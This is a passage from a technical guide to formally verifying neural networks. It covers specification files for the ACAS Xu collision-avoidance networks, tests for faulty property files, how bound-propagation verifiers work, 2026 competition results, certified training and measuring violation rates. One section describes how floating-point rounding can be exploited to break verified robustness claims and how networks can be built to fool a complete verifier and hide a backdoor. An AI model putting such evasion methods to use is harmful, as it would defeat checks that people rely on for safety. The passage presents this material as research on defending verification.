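With scores of −2 and 3, for example, this gives −2 + 5 = 3. Three such steps reduce four scores to one. The extended network has two outputs, the score for "clear of conflict" and the highest score for any turn. Property 3 holds if the turn score is always higher.

CAISAR can edit networks in this way automatically. Suppose the outputs of two networks must not differ by more than 0.125 on any input. A tool can join the networks and add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other, so the verifier only has to bound a single number.

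The method also helps with rules that the file format cannot express. VNN-LIB has addition, subtraction and multiplication, but no sines or cosines. In an electrical grid, the power that flows along a line depends on sines and cosines of voltage angles. If a network plans how much each power station generates, extra layers can calculate the resulting flows, and the file needs only to limit the flow on each line. The verifier must still be able to bound sines and cosines. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, supports trigonometric functions, but many verifiers handle only a few kinds of layer.

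The drawback is that most of the property is now in the weights of the added layers, where a reviewer is unlikely to look. The property file contains only the condition that one output exceeds another. The verified network is also no longer the deployed one, so a team should add the layers with a script that starts from the deployed network's file, and test that script separately.

### Drafts by language models

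Language models can write specifications from plain-language requirements. The available error rates are for specifications of conventional software rather than neural networks, so they are only a rough guide.

For comparison, Req2Spec, a tool that predates this use of language models, formalised 222 automotive requirements from Bosch with 71% accuracy, according to *Working Document -- Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (2025). That leaves about 64 requirements that it formalised incorrectly.

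Many of the errors language models make in specifications are easy to notice. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) sorted 1,652 errors in specifications for a program verifier. Of these, 23% were compilation errors, 71% were omissions of something the verifier needed to complete the proof or similar practical faults, and 6% were errors of logic. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how many specifications were wrong.

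Logic errors are more dangerous because the specification can still look right and compile. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives the example of a program that must return the first of the longest strings in a list. The model's specification required every position where the answer appears to come no later than every position where a longest string appears. If the list is "a", "a", the answer appears at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 to be at most 0, which no program can satisfy.

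The result most relevant to safety comes from *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), which gave models incorrect programs together with their requirements. The models wrote a specification that was both valid and true to the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. In fewer cases, the faulty program passed verification, more often because the specification reproduced the program's mistake than because it was too weak. Stronger models wrote fewer invalid specifications, but also more complex ones that the researchers could not settle either way.

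A team could reduce this risk by giving the model the requirement and the meaning of each input, but not the network or its outputs. A person still has to approve the draft because, as *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains, a mistake in the draft leads to a correct proof of the wrong specification. The draft is easier to review if the model writes it in a language such as Vehicle or CAISAR, where the limits appear in feet.

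Language models may also be useful for sorting requirements before anyone formalises them. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a tool that splits a text into single requirements, sets aside those that can't be verified with the available model of the system, and formalises the rest. It worked reliably in three scenarios, which is a small sample.

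### Testing the file

Each mistake in this table can produce a valid file, so the verifier runs without an error message:

| Mistake | Example from ACAS Xu | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Empty precondition | The heading is at least 3.10 (in radians) and at most 0.5 (rescaled). No input fits, so every network gets "proved". | Delete the output clause. The verdict should be "satisfiable". |
| No negation | A network that always advises "clear of conflict" gets "proved". | Run the file on a network that always breaks the property. |
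| Wrong units | The file gives the distance as 1,500 to 1,800 on the rescaled axis, which means 17,000 to 20,500 miles. | Convert every limit back into ordinary units. |
| Wrong sign | Someone runs the original file on MathWorks' reversed scores. A "counterexample" is then an input where "clear of conflict" is the least likely advice. | Run the network where the right advice is obvious, and see whether that score is lowest or highest. |
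| Wrong class order | Someone writes `Y[0,1]` for "clear of conflict", which is the score for "weak left". | Run the network on several such situations, one for each advisory. |

The last mistake is easy to make because tutorials differ. NNV's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, written for another verifier, numbers the outputs from 1, while VNN-LIB numbers them from 0. The NNV tutorial also lists "weak right" before "strong left", while CAISAR's tutorial lists them in the opposite order. The order of the four turns doesn't affect property 3, but the wrong order would make property 7, which forbids strong turns, forbid a weak one.

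The first two mistakes can be caught in seconds by running the verifier on two artificial networks. Both have all their weights set to zero, so the constants chosen for the last layer determine the output, whatever the input. If those constants give scores of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, the network always advises "clear of conflict", and the verifier must return "satisfiable" for the property 3 file. It must return "unsatisfiable" when the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, because the network then never gives that advice.

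You can test the precondition by checking individual situations against it. An intruder 1,650 feet away and directly ahead, with a relative heading of 3.12 radians and both aircraft flying at 1,100 feet per second, should satisfy every input assertion. The same intruder at 1,900 feet should fail exactly one assertion. The test should rescale these numbers with the software that runs on the aircraft, so that it also reveals any difference between how that software and the file scale the inputs.

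Comparing the file with someone else's version can also reveal errors. For property 4, MathWorks' table gives the intruder's speed as 0 to 400 feet per second, but CAISAR's example has 700 to 800. At least one does not match Katz and colleagues' definition, and a proof for one version would not cover any input in the other.

Finally, a new file can be checked against known results for the ACAS Xu networks. MathWorks got the same results for property 3 as the competition. A new file should reproduce the three violations as well as the 42 proofs, since a verifier would return "proved" for every network if the file's precondition were empty. However, this test cannot reveal a fault that all the files share, such as the missing headings just above −π.

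## Running the verifier and reading its answer

Once the property file has passed its tests, the verifier can run. How far its answer can be trusted depends on how it reached that answer. α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition in 2025 and 2026, first bounds the network's output with straight lines. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases.

### Bounding the output with straight lines

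Interval arithmetic could not prove y ≤ 1.5 for the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), because it loses the link between the two neurons. Linear bound propagation keeps that link by writing each bound as a formula in x1 and x2:

1. Find the range of each ReLU's input. Here both lie between −1 and 1.
2. Enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2, the line that joins the two ends of its graph.
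3. Substitute the lines into the formula for the output: y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

Both inputs cancel, so the verifier can prove the property without splitting. Usually some terms remain, and the verifier calculates the largest value they can take over the input region. In a deeper network, it repeats the substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs.

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(z), so the slope of the lower line can be chosen. For the same network, this gives y ≥ (α1 − α2)(x1 − x2). With slopes of 1 and 0, the lower bound is −1. With equal slopes, it is 0, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes in small steps to tighten the bounds. Every slope in the range gives a correct bound, so a poor choice can only make the bound looser.

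### Splitting when the bounds are too loose

The triangle network, which adds up the distances between three inputs, needs the second stage. Its true maximum is 2, but the straight lines allow each distance to reach 1, for a total of 3. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the program can proceed as follows:

1. Split on whether x1 or x2 is larger. Where x1 ≥ x2, the first distance is exactly x1 − x2, but the total can still reach 3.
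2. Split that half on x2 and x3. Where x1 ≥ x2 ≥ x3, the first two distances add up to x1 − x3. The total is at most x1 − x3 + 1, which never exceeds 2, so this case is finished.
3. Where x2 is the smallest, the bound is still 3, so split on x1 and x3. The total is then twice the distance from x2 to the larger of the two, which is at most 2.

The other half works the same way. The proof needs six final cases, while fixing all three signs from the start would give eight.

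The program also has to use each split when it bounds the other neurons. The partner neuron's input is x2 − x1, which can reach 1 over the whole square. Where x1 ≥ x2, the program can add β(x1 − x2) to this input and still get a valid upper bound, because the added term is never negative there. With β = 1 the bound drops to 0, which shows that the partner is off, so one split fixes the state of both neurons.

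α,β-CROWN runs these calculations on a graphics processor. It also adds extra inequalities, called cutting planes, that rule out impossible combinations of neurons, and it can pass smaller networks to a conventional optimisation program. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a technique introduced that year discards parts of the region that already have a proof, which cut the running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

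SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, gives an idea of how much splitting adds. It searches for a counterexample, tries the straight-line bounds with adjusted slopes, and then stops without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, so most counterexamples are fairly easy to find. But it found only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982, because most proofs take more work.

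### What the best verifiers solved in 2026

Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on 24 sets of problems in the regular track. Each set was worth up to 100 points, and a wrong answer lost 15 times as many points as a right one earned. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT (1,814), NeuralSAT (1,726) and NNV (1,150). Vibecheck was a new tool that developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

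The winner solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. The table shows its results on seven of the sets.

| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Inputs that one problem covers | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The region of one of the ten properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around reworded versions of one sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
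| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | Every pair of inputs between −2 and 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera movements of, for example, 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of one brightness level to every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
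| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes of up to 1 to 15 brightness levels to every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Every problem for VGG-16, the largest network, has a proof, while most of the unsolved problems in the table involve vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the type of layer and the size of the region. A proof for a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre covers far less than a moving robot would need.

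### Why the solved share is not a safety score

A competition problem counts as solved if the verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Of the 3,164 solved problems, 37% ended in a counterexample. The winning verifier solved 80% of the traffic sign problems, all by finding counterexamples.

The share also depends on how the people who proposed each set chose its problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the vision transformer set and removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample and every image that a simple method could verify. For another set of image classifiers, the team removed images that were easy to verify but kept some with known counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the set.

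The "Challenging Certified Training" set shows how much this matters. In an earlier full run of α,β-CROWN on its six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, only 5% of the 60,000 problems timed out. The researcher who proposed the set then picked 60 problems for the same networks, deliberately including many slow ones, and the winner solved 63% of them.

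Some verification problems are hard only because of how the network is written. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The share of problems a verifier solves can then fall even though the network's behaviour has not changed.

The two vision transformers are also much smaller than those in practical use, with two or three layers and three attention heads, because larger ones are too hard to verify. They label about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly, so even if every problem had a proof, they would still mislabel about four images in ten.

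Certified accuracy is a more useful figure. It is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that the label cannot change within the radius. Wrong labels, counterexamples and time-outs all count as failures. The figure still covers only small changes to the test images.

### What rounding does to a proof

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results, so the order of operations can change a network's output. For example, if a program using 32-bit floating-point numbers starts with 16,777,216, adds 1 and then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0, because the sum rounds back to 16,777,216. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

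Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to break proofs from MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that its label is stable.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted input that comes closest to changing the label.
3. Change the pixels of that input at random, by up to 0.0000002 at a time, until the network as it runs on a real computer gives a different label.

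They tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of running the network, and 82 of the 320 attempts succeeded. The method that calculates one type of layer fastest, and rounds the most, accounted for 32 of the successes. An attacker has to construct such inputs, and they all lie at the edge of what the verifier can prove. Ordinary inputs are much less likely to cause the problem.

Looser bounds give some accidental protection. The straight-line method alone, without splitting, verified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still fooled it with a network they built for the purpose. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also built networks whose real robustness differs from what a complete verifier calculates. An attacker could use such a network to hide a backdoor, a fault that only certain inputs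 trigger. This matters most when verifying a network supplied by somebody else.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a radius of 0.1 and then claiming only 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because the verifier's own calculations also round and a network can magnify small errors. For a trusted network, a wide margin is still reasonable evidence. If the limit is 1.5 and the verifier proves y ≤ 1, rounding would have to cause an error of 0.5 to break the limit.

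There are three more rigorous remedies:

- **Round outwards.** The verifier rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. The proof then holds only for the ways of running the network that the analysis allows for, so the verifier's developers should state which ones these are.
- **Use whole numbers.** Sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order. Converting a trained network to whole numbers changes its weights, however, so the converted network needs its own proof. Tumlin and colleagues verified a digit classifier while the weights in one layer varied by as much as 8-bit storage would round them. Their proofs covered 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. They do not yet model the whole-number arithmetic itself.
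- **Verify the program code.** General software verifiers can analyse the code that runs the network, including its rounding, but few can cope with the size of the task. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested several on 912 tasks. One of them, ESBMC, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another, CBMC, gave 371 correct answers but also reported 121 violations that did not exist.

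### Whether the verified network is the deployed one

The verifier reads an exported copy of the network, usually in the ONNX format. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between this copy and the running system the "implementation gap". Exporting is still largely manual, and nobody verifies the result. The ONNX file also doesn't fix the order of calculations, so the software that runs the network may merge layers to save time or choose a different algorithm depending on the hardware.

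These differences can be noticeable. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms. Another study found a 6% difference for a whole image-recognition system, including the camera and image processing.

A team can reduce the gap with ordinary engineering:

- Export the network from the exact version that will go into use, and keep both files.
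- Run both on the same large set of inputs, on the hardware that the system will use, and record the largest difference in each output.
- Compare that difference with the margin in the proof.
- Fix the versions of all software involved, and repeat the comparison after any update.

These are tests, so they can reveal a mismatch but cannot prove that none exists.

### Wrong answers and checkable proofs

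Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 regular track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one.

A false proof would probably go unnoticed in the vision transformer set, because the set leaves out images with known counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the set, while the winner proved only 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

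The guarantee behind an "unsatisfiable" verdict depends on the tool and its mode. SobolBox reports "unsatisfiable" when a search of sampled inputs finds no violation, which its developer says is not a sound proof. The competition accepted 115 such answers for ACAS Xu because they were correct. NNV also has a mode that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Anyone who relies on a verdict should record which tool and mode produced it, and repeat important proofs with a second tool that uses a different method.

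Counterexamples are easier to check, but rounding causes trouble here as well. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that lay slightly outside the permitted region. This changed the problem, and a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every input to meet the precondition exactly. They then ran the network in one fixed software environment:

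| Output in the fixed environment | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Breaks the postcondition exactly | Correct, and any tool that answered "proved" is wrong |
| Breaks it only if a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed | Full points, but no penalty for tools that answered "proved" |
| Does not break it even with the tolerance | Incorrect |

Two tools can therefore still contradict each other without a penalty. This seems to have happened on a set of 50 cruise-control problems. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. Together, 34 and 17 make 51, one more than the number of problems, yet none of the three tools lost points. A team with a borderline result like this should treat the property as unproved, because there is no safety margin left if the outcome depends on the fourth decimal place.

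A proof certificate makes a "proved" verdict checkable too. It is a record of the proof that a much simpler program can verify. In the two-neuron network, for example, take the case where x1 ≥ x2. A counterexample to y ≤ 1.5 would have to satisfy three inequalities:

- x1 − x2 > 1.5
- −x1 ≥ −1
- x2 ≥ 0

Adding the inequalities gives 0 > 0.5, which is impossible. The certificate lists the cases, which inequalities to add, and how many times to add each. The checker only has to do the sums and confirm that the cases cover the whole region.

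The verifier Marabou can produce certificates of this kind. Its own checker uses rounded arithmetic, so researchers wrote another in Imandra, a language that supports formal proofs about programs. The new checker uses exact arithmetic but is slower. The competition's organisers want to require certificates eventually. A certificate protects against bugs in the verifier, but the exported network may still differ from the deployed one.

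### After a counterexample

Suppose the team has confirmed that a counterexample is real and can occur in operation. It then has four options, shown here for the two-neuron network, which breaks y ≤ 0.8 at the input (1, 0):

| Option | For this network | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Add examples near (1, 0) with acceptable outputs | Every property again |
| Restrict the inputs | Allow only inputs up to 0.8, where the property has a proof | That the system detects other inputs and has a safe response to them |
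| Add a runtime guard | Replace any output above 0.8 with 0.8 | That 0.8 is a safe output wherever the guard steps in |
| Change the specification | Require y ≤ 1 | That the rest of the system is safe with outputs up to 1 |

A verifier normally returns one counterexample, but there may be many more around it. Retraining on that input alone may only shift the failure to nearby inputs. For some networks, NNV can calculate the complete set of inputs that break the property, which is a much better basis for retraining or for restricting the inputs.

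Runtime guards are attractive because they are simple enough to verify. The guard in the table equals y − ReLU(y − 0.8), so a team can add it to the network as an extra layer and prove the property for the combination. A guard works well if a safe fallback exists, such as full braking for the car that follows another. Guarding ACAS Xu is harder because a guard that blocked a wrong "clear of conflict" would then have to select a turn, and turning the wrong way could cause a collision.

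Changing the specification is justified only if the new limit is acceptable for reasons that don't depend on the network's behaviour, as the failures of ACAS Xu property 2 showed.

### After a time-out

A time-out leaves the property undecided, even if a long search found no counterexample. Giving the verifier more time or trying another tool takes the least effort. If neither works, the team has to make the problem easier.

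**Splitting the region** produces smaller problems that can run in parallel. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 of them. Some may finish even if others don't, and the team then knows which part of the region still lacks a proof. This works poorly for images. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of just ten of them gives 1,024 problems.

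The team can **weaken the property** by reducing the radius or loosening the limit on the output. The weaker property needs its own justification, because a radius that the verifier can handle may be too small to matter.

**A smaller network can be easier to verify.** In "Challenging Certified Training", widening an image classifier raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of time-outs rose from 6.6% to 14.3% and certified accuracy fell from 66.0% to 60.3%. For a system that needs proofs, the narrower network is the better choice. Width made little difference to the time-outs at a larger radius, so both sizes are worth testing.

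### Training a network to satisfy a property

Networks trained only for accuracy often break other required properties, so a team can add a penalty during training for breaking them. For the property y ≤ 0.8, the penalty could be ReLU(y − 0.8), which is zero wherever the property holds and 0.2 at the input (1, 0), where y = 1. Vehicle generates the penalty from the specification, which avoids the mismatches between training and verification that Cordeiro and colleagues report even for simple robustness properties.

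Penalizing violations at individual inputs does not rule out violations at the inputs between them. Adversarial training addresses this by searching the region for the worst input it can find and training on that. This makes violations rarer, but the search can miss some.

Certified training applies the penalty to a computed bound that covers the whole region. With interval arithmetic, the bound for the two-neuron network is 2, so the penalty is 1.2. Once training lowers the bound to 0.8, the property is proved.

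This explains much of the loss of accuracy. Suppose training lowers the bound only by scaling down the output. Multiplying y by 0.8 would satisfy the property, because the true maximum is 1. But the interval bound is 2, so training has to multiply y by 0.4. The network then outputs 40% of the true distance, when the property would have allowed 80%. A looser bound would make this unnecessary loss of accuracy larger.

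The six image classifiers in "Challenging Certified Training" came from a method that combines adversarial and certified training. The table gives the results for the narrower version of each network:

| Images | Radius | Labelled correctly | Labelled correctly and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 types of object) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 types of object) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

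Networks trained in the ordinary way label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training for a radius of two brightness levels lowers this to 83.5%, and training for eight levels lowers it to 57.2%. These are among the best results for this kind of training. If a wrong label is itself dangerous, protection against changes that people can barely see doesn't justify mislabeling 43% of unaltered images.

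The trade-off can be much better for control systems with few inputs. One set in the competition contains pairs of networks that act as safety certificates for simple control tasks. In each pair, one network had ordinary training and the other was trained further to meet the safety conditions. The winner proved six of the 12 networks safe and found counterexamples for the other six. This is consistent with the extra training having worked every time, but the published totals don't show which networks passed.

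## Measuring how far a network falls short of a property

After finding a counterexample, the team must then work out how serious the failure is. It can try to prove weaker properties to find out how bad the wrong outputs can get. It can also measure the share of the input region where the property fails.

### A hierarchy of acceptable outputs

*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) starts from a safety hierarchy, a series of sets of acceptable outputs ordered from strict to lenient. The strictest set contains only the outputs the team wants, and each later set adds some that the team would tolerate. A network is safe on a region if its output always falls in the strictest set. The paper calls the network "abstract safe" if its output always falls in one of the more lenient sets.

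Their worked example is a network with three inputs and five outputs, which chooses the output with the highest score. Outputs 2, 3 and 5 are safe, output 1 is tolerable, and output 4 is unsafe. The first two inputs lie between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives these scores for two ranges of the third input:

| Output | Status | Score if the third input is 0.8 to 1 | Score if the third input is 0 to 1 |
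|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tolerable | 2.3 to 7.4 | 0.8 to 7.4 |
| 2 | Safe | 7.8 to 14.7 | 3.5 to 15.5 |
| 3 | Safe | 5.4 to 6.62 | 3.4 to 6.7 |
| 4 | Unsafe | −11 to −5.2 | −11 to −0.5 |
| 5 | Safe | 7.8 to 17.4 | 3.2 to 18.2 |

The network cannot choose an output if its highest possible score is below another output's lowest. With the narrow range, output 2 always scores at least 7.8, which rules out outputs 1, 3 and 4. The network must choose 2 or 5, so it is safe.

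With the wide range, output 2 is guaranteed to score at least 3.5, which rules out only output 4. Output 1 might now win, so the verdict changes to "abstract safe". The analysis still fully proves a weaker property, that the network never chooses output 4.

Because interval bounds are loose, this calculation alone doesn't show that the network ever selects output 1. The researchers searched the wider region and found a small part where it does. If they had found none, splitting the region further could have restored the "safe" verdict.

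Each level of a hierarchy is an ordinary property, which a team can write in VNN-LIB and give to any verifier. Checking the levels together can save work, because one calculation of the bounds can settle several of them. In the worst case, the problem is still as hard as ordinary verification.

### Results for a robot and for photographs

Marzari and colleagues applied a hierarchy to a simulated robot that follows a person without bumping into them. They disturbed its camera images in three ways: a white patch of light, slight noise on every input, and a sensor failure that turns some pixels in a patch black.

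| Situation | Light patch | Noise | Sensor failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The person walks towards the robot | Tolerable | Tolerable | Unsafe |
| 2. The person walks away | Safe | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3. The person approaches from behind | Safe | Safe | Safe |

An ordinary verifier would report a violation for all three disturbances in situation 1. The hierarchy shows that sensor failure is the worst of them, because the robot may no longer back away fast enough.

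The result depends on what "tolerable" means. In situation 1, an output is safe if the robot reverses at a speed of at least 0.4 and hardly turns. The published thresholds for a tolerable output keep the same minimum speed but allow any amount of turning. The paper's main text also describes a slow retreat as tolerable, but those thresholds would exclude it. The robot verdicts are also weaker than proofs because they come from ε-ProVe, which relies on random samples.

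For photographs, the researchers used α,β-CROWN on 50 CIFAR-10 images, with a 100-second limit per image. The middle level of their hierarchy accepts any label from the same narrow group, such as mammals. The most lenient level only separates animals from vehicles.

| Largest change to any pixel | Acceptable labels | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | The exact label | 46 | 4 | 0 |
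| 1/255 | The same narrow group | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | Animal or vehicle | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | The exact label | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | The same narrow group | 36 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | Animal or vehicle | 45 | 1 | 4 |

Weaker properties are easier to prove, so there are fewer time-outs and fewer violations. However, the hierarchy counts a horse as both a mammal and a land vehicle, so mistaking a horse for a car is tolerable at both lenient levels. A reader may not expect this from "animal or vehicle".

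### Is it tolerable to confuse a stop sign with a yield sign?

The paper's main illustration puts stop signs and yield signs in one group, "critical safety signs". Confusing the two is then tolerable, while reading either as a speed limit is not. But the two confusions have different consequences:

| Sign on the road | Network's label | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Stop | Stops when it only had to give way |
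| Stop | Yield | Slows down, and drives on if it detects no traffic |

The first mistake delays the car and carries a small risk that the car behind doesn't expect the stop. The second can cause a collision, since a junction may have a stop sign because drivers can't see the crossing traffic until they reach it. A hierarchy that puts both signs in one group rates these mistakes as equally serious.

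One remedy is to make the tolerance depend on the true sign. The property can allow "yield" or "stop" for a photograph of a yield sign, but only "stop" for a photograph of a stop sign. This needs no new method, because a local robustness property is already defined around one reference image with a known label.

The other remedy is to change the rest of the system. Marzari and colleagues suggest that a label from the group could trigger a fallback, such as slowing down and stopping even if the sign is a yield sign. If the car stops for both labels, the weaker property is enough to guarantee that it stops at the stop sign, although it also stops at every yield sign. Without the fallback, the same proof does not rule out the hazard.

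An obvious objection to such hierarchies is that the analyst decides what is tolerable. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge this subjectivity but reply that the field already accepts this kind, because analysts normally base their choices on domain knowledge and how the system will operate.

Someone has to choose every specification, including the ACAS Xu thresholds. But that doesn't justify any particular hierarchy, and a hierarchy gives the analyst more room to be generous, because almost any network passes if the last set is wide enough. Each added output therefore needs to be justified by what the rest of the system does with it.

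### Counting the inputs that fail

A hierarchy grades the outputs, but it treats a region the same whether one input in it fails or nearly all do. The violation rate captures this difference by measuring the share of covered inputs that break the property. For the two-input network, whose output y is the distance between x1 and x2, the property y ≤ 0.8 fails in two triangular corners of the input square, each with area 0.2² / 2 = 0.02, so the violation rate is 4%.

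*The #DNN-Verification Problem* describes how to calculate the rate exactly with an ordinary verifier:

1. Ask whether any input in the region breaks the property. If none does, the region's violation rate is 0.
2. Otherwise, ask whether any input satisfies it. If none does, the rate is 100%.
3. If the region contains both kinds of input, cut it in half and repeat both questions for each half.
4. Add up the sizes of the pieces in which every input fails.

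For the two-input network, suppose the program keeps cutting until the undecided pieces are squares with sides of 1/16. Of the 256 squares of that size, 6 contain only violations and 14 contain both violating and non-violating inputs. The violation rate is therefore between 6/256 and 20/256, or 2.3% and 7.8%.

Further cuts narrow this range but never reduce it to a single value, because the pieces are rectangles and the edge of the failing region is diagonal. To get an exact count, the paper treats the inputs as a grid of separate points. With points spaced 0.01 apart, the square contains 10,201 points, and 420 of them (4.1%) violate the property.

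Counting violations is harder than finding a single counterexample. The counting problem belongs to #P, a class of problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has rather than whether it has any. The proof that it is hard reuses the network that Katz and colleagues built from a 3-SAT puzzle. With inputs of 0 or 1, each solution to the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violation, so anyone who could count the violations quickly could also count the solutions quickly. Counting 3-SAT solutions is among the hardest problems in #P.

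Exact counting took between three and four hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

The paper therefore adds a randomised method, CountingProVe. It cuts the region so that about half of a sample of violations falls on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats. Once the remaining piece is small enough, it counts the violations there exactly and scales the number up. It runs this whole procedure 350 times, lowers each estimate slightly, and takes the smallest as a lower limit for the violation rate. Applying the same procedure to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper limit. Each limit has at least a 99% probability of being correct.

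The ACAS Xu results aren't yet precise enough for one advertised use of such counts, which is picking the safest of several networks that all have counterexamples. CountingProVe ran for about four hours on each of 34 networks, and its intervals for the violation rate of property 2 were 2.8 percentage points wide on average. All 34 intervals contain 2.4%, so the networks could all have the same violation rate.

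### Listing the regions where a property holds

A violation rate doesn't show where the violations are. In 2024, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, introduced ε-ProVe, which returns a list of boxes in the input space where the property holds, apart from a small permitted error. It works much like exact counting but replaces the verifier with random samples:

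1. Add a layer to the network so that a single output is at least zero exactly when the property holds. For y ≤ 0.8, this output is 0.8 − y.
2. Draw n random inputs from the current box and record the lowest and highest output.
3. If the lowest is at least zero, list the box as safe. If the highest is below zero, list it as unsafe.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half and return to step 2 for each half.
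5. Stop cutting when the sides reach a chosen minimum length, ε, and leave any undecided boxes off the safe list.

A box can contain violations that the samples missed. If less than a share R of the box satisfies the property, the chance that all n samples satisfy it is below Rⁿ. For R = 99.5%, about 1,380 samples push that chance below 0.1% for a single box. The same confidence for 10,000 boxes at once takes only about 3,220 samples per box, because the chance shrinks exponentially with n. The researchers used 3,500, which gives 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of the volume of every listed box violates the property.

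This guarantee allows small faults to go unnoticed. The violations of y ≤ 0.99 make up 0.01% of the input square. About 70% of the time, ε-ProVe would find no violation among its first 3,500 samples and then list the whole square as safe. The guarantee would still be true, since 0.01% is well below 0.5%.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the share of the safe region that the boxes cover, but this bound can be weak. If the safe region divides into boxes whose sides are at least k times ε, the listed boxes cover at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, the bound is 33% with five inputs and less than 1% with 22.

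The actual coverage was much better:

| Network | Boxes | Listed as safe | Safe according to another method | ε-ProVe's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, first network | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% (exact count) | 0.4 seconds |
| Two inputs, second network | 251 | 43.7% | 44.5% (exact count) | 0.3 seconds |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% (a million samples) | 61 seconds |
| ACAS Xu N2,1, property 2 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% (a million samples) | 27 seconds |

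Sound methods can also produce such lists, without the permitted error. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the share part of the property by requiring the postcondition to hold on at least a proportion p of the region's volume. In one test, an aircraft climbs while an intruder below it descends, so the right advice is "clear of conflict". PREMAP proved in 5.6 seconds that the network gives this advice on at least 90.8% of the region, but the proof does not show whether it does so on the other 9.2%.

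Long lists are hard to use. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, report that ε-ProVe can break a region into so many boxes that it runs out of memory. Their replacement, RF-ProVe, trains many small decision trees on sampled inputs and takes candidate boxes from them. It then draws fresh samples from any box that has too few and discards the box if one of them fails. They compared the methods on an aerospace control task called Dubinsrejoin, with a target of 90% coverage:

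| Method | Boxes | Share of the target region covered | Error within the boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | None | 656 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 seconds |
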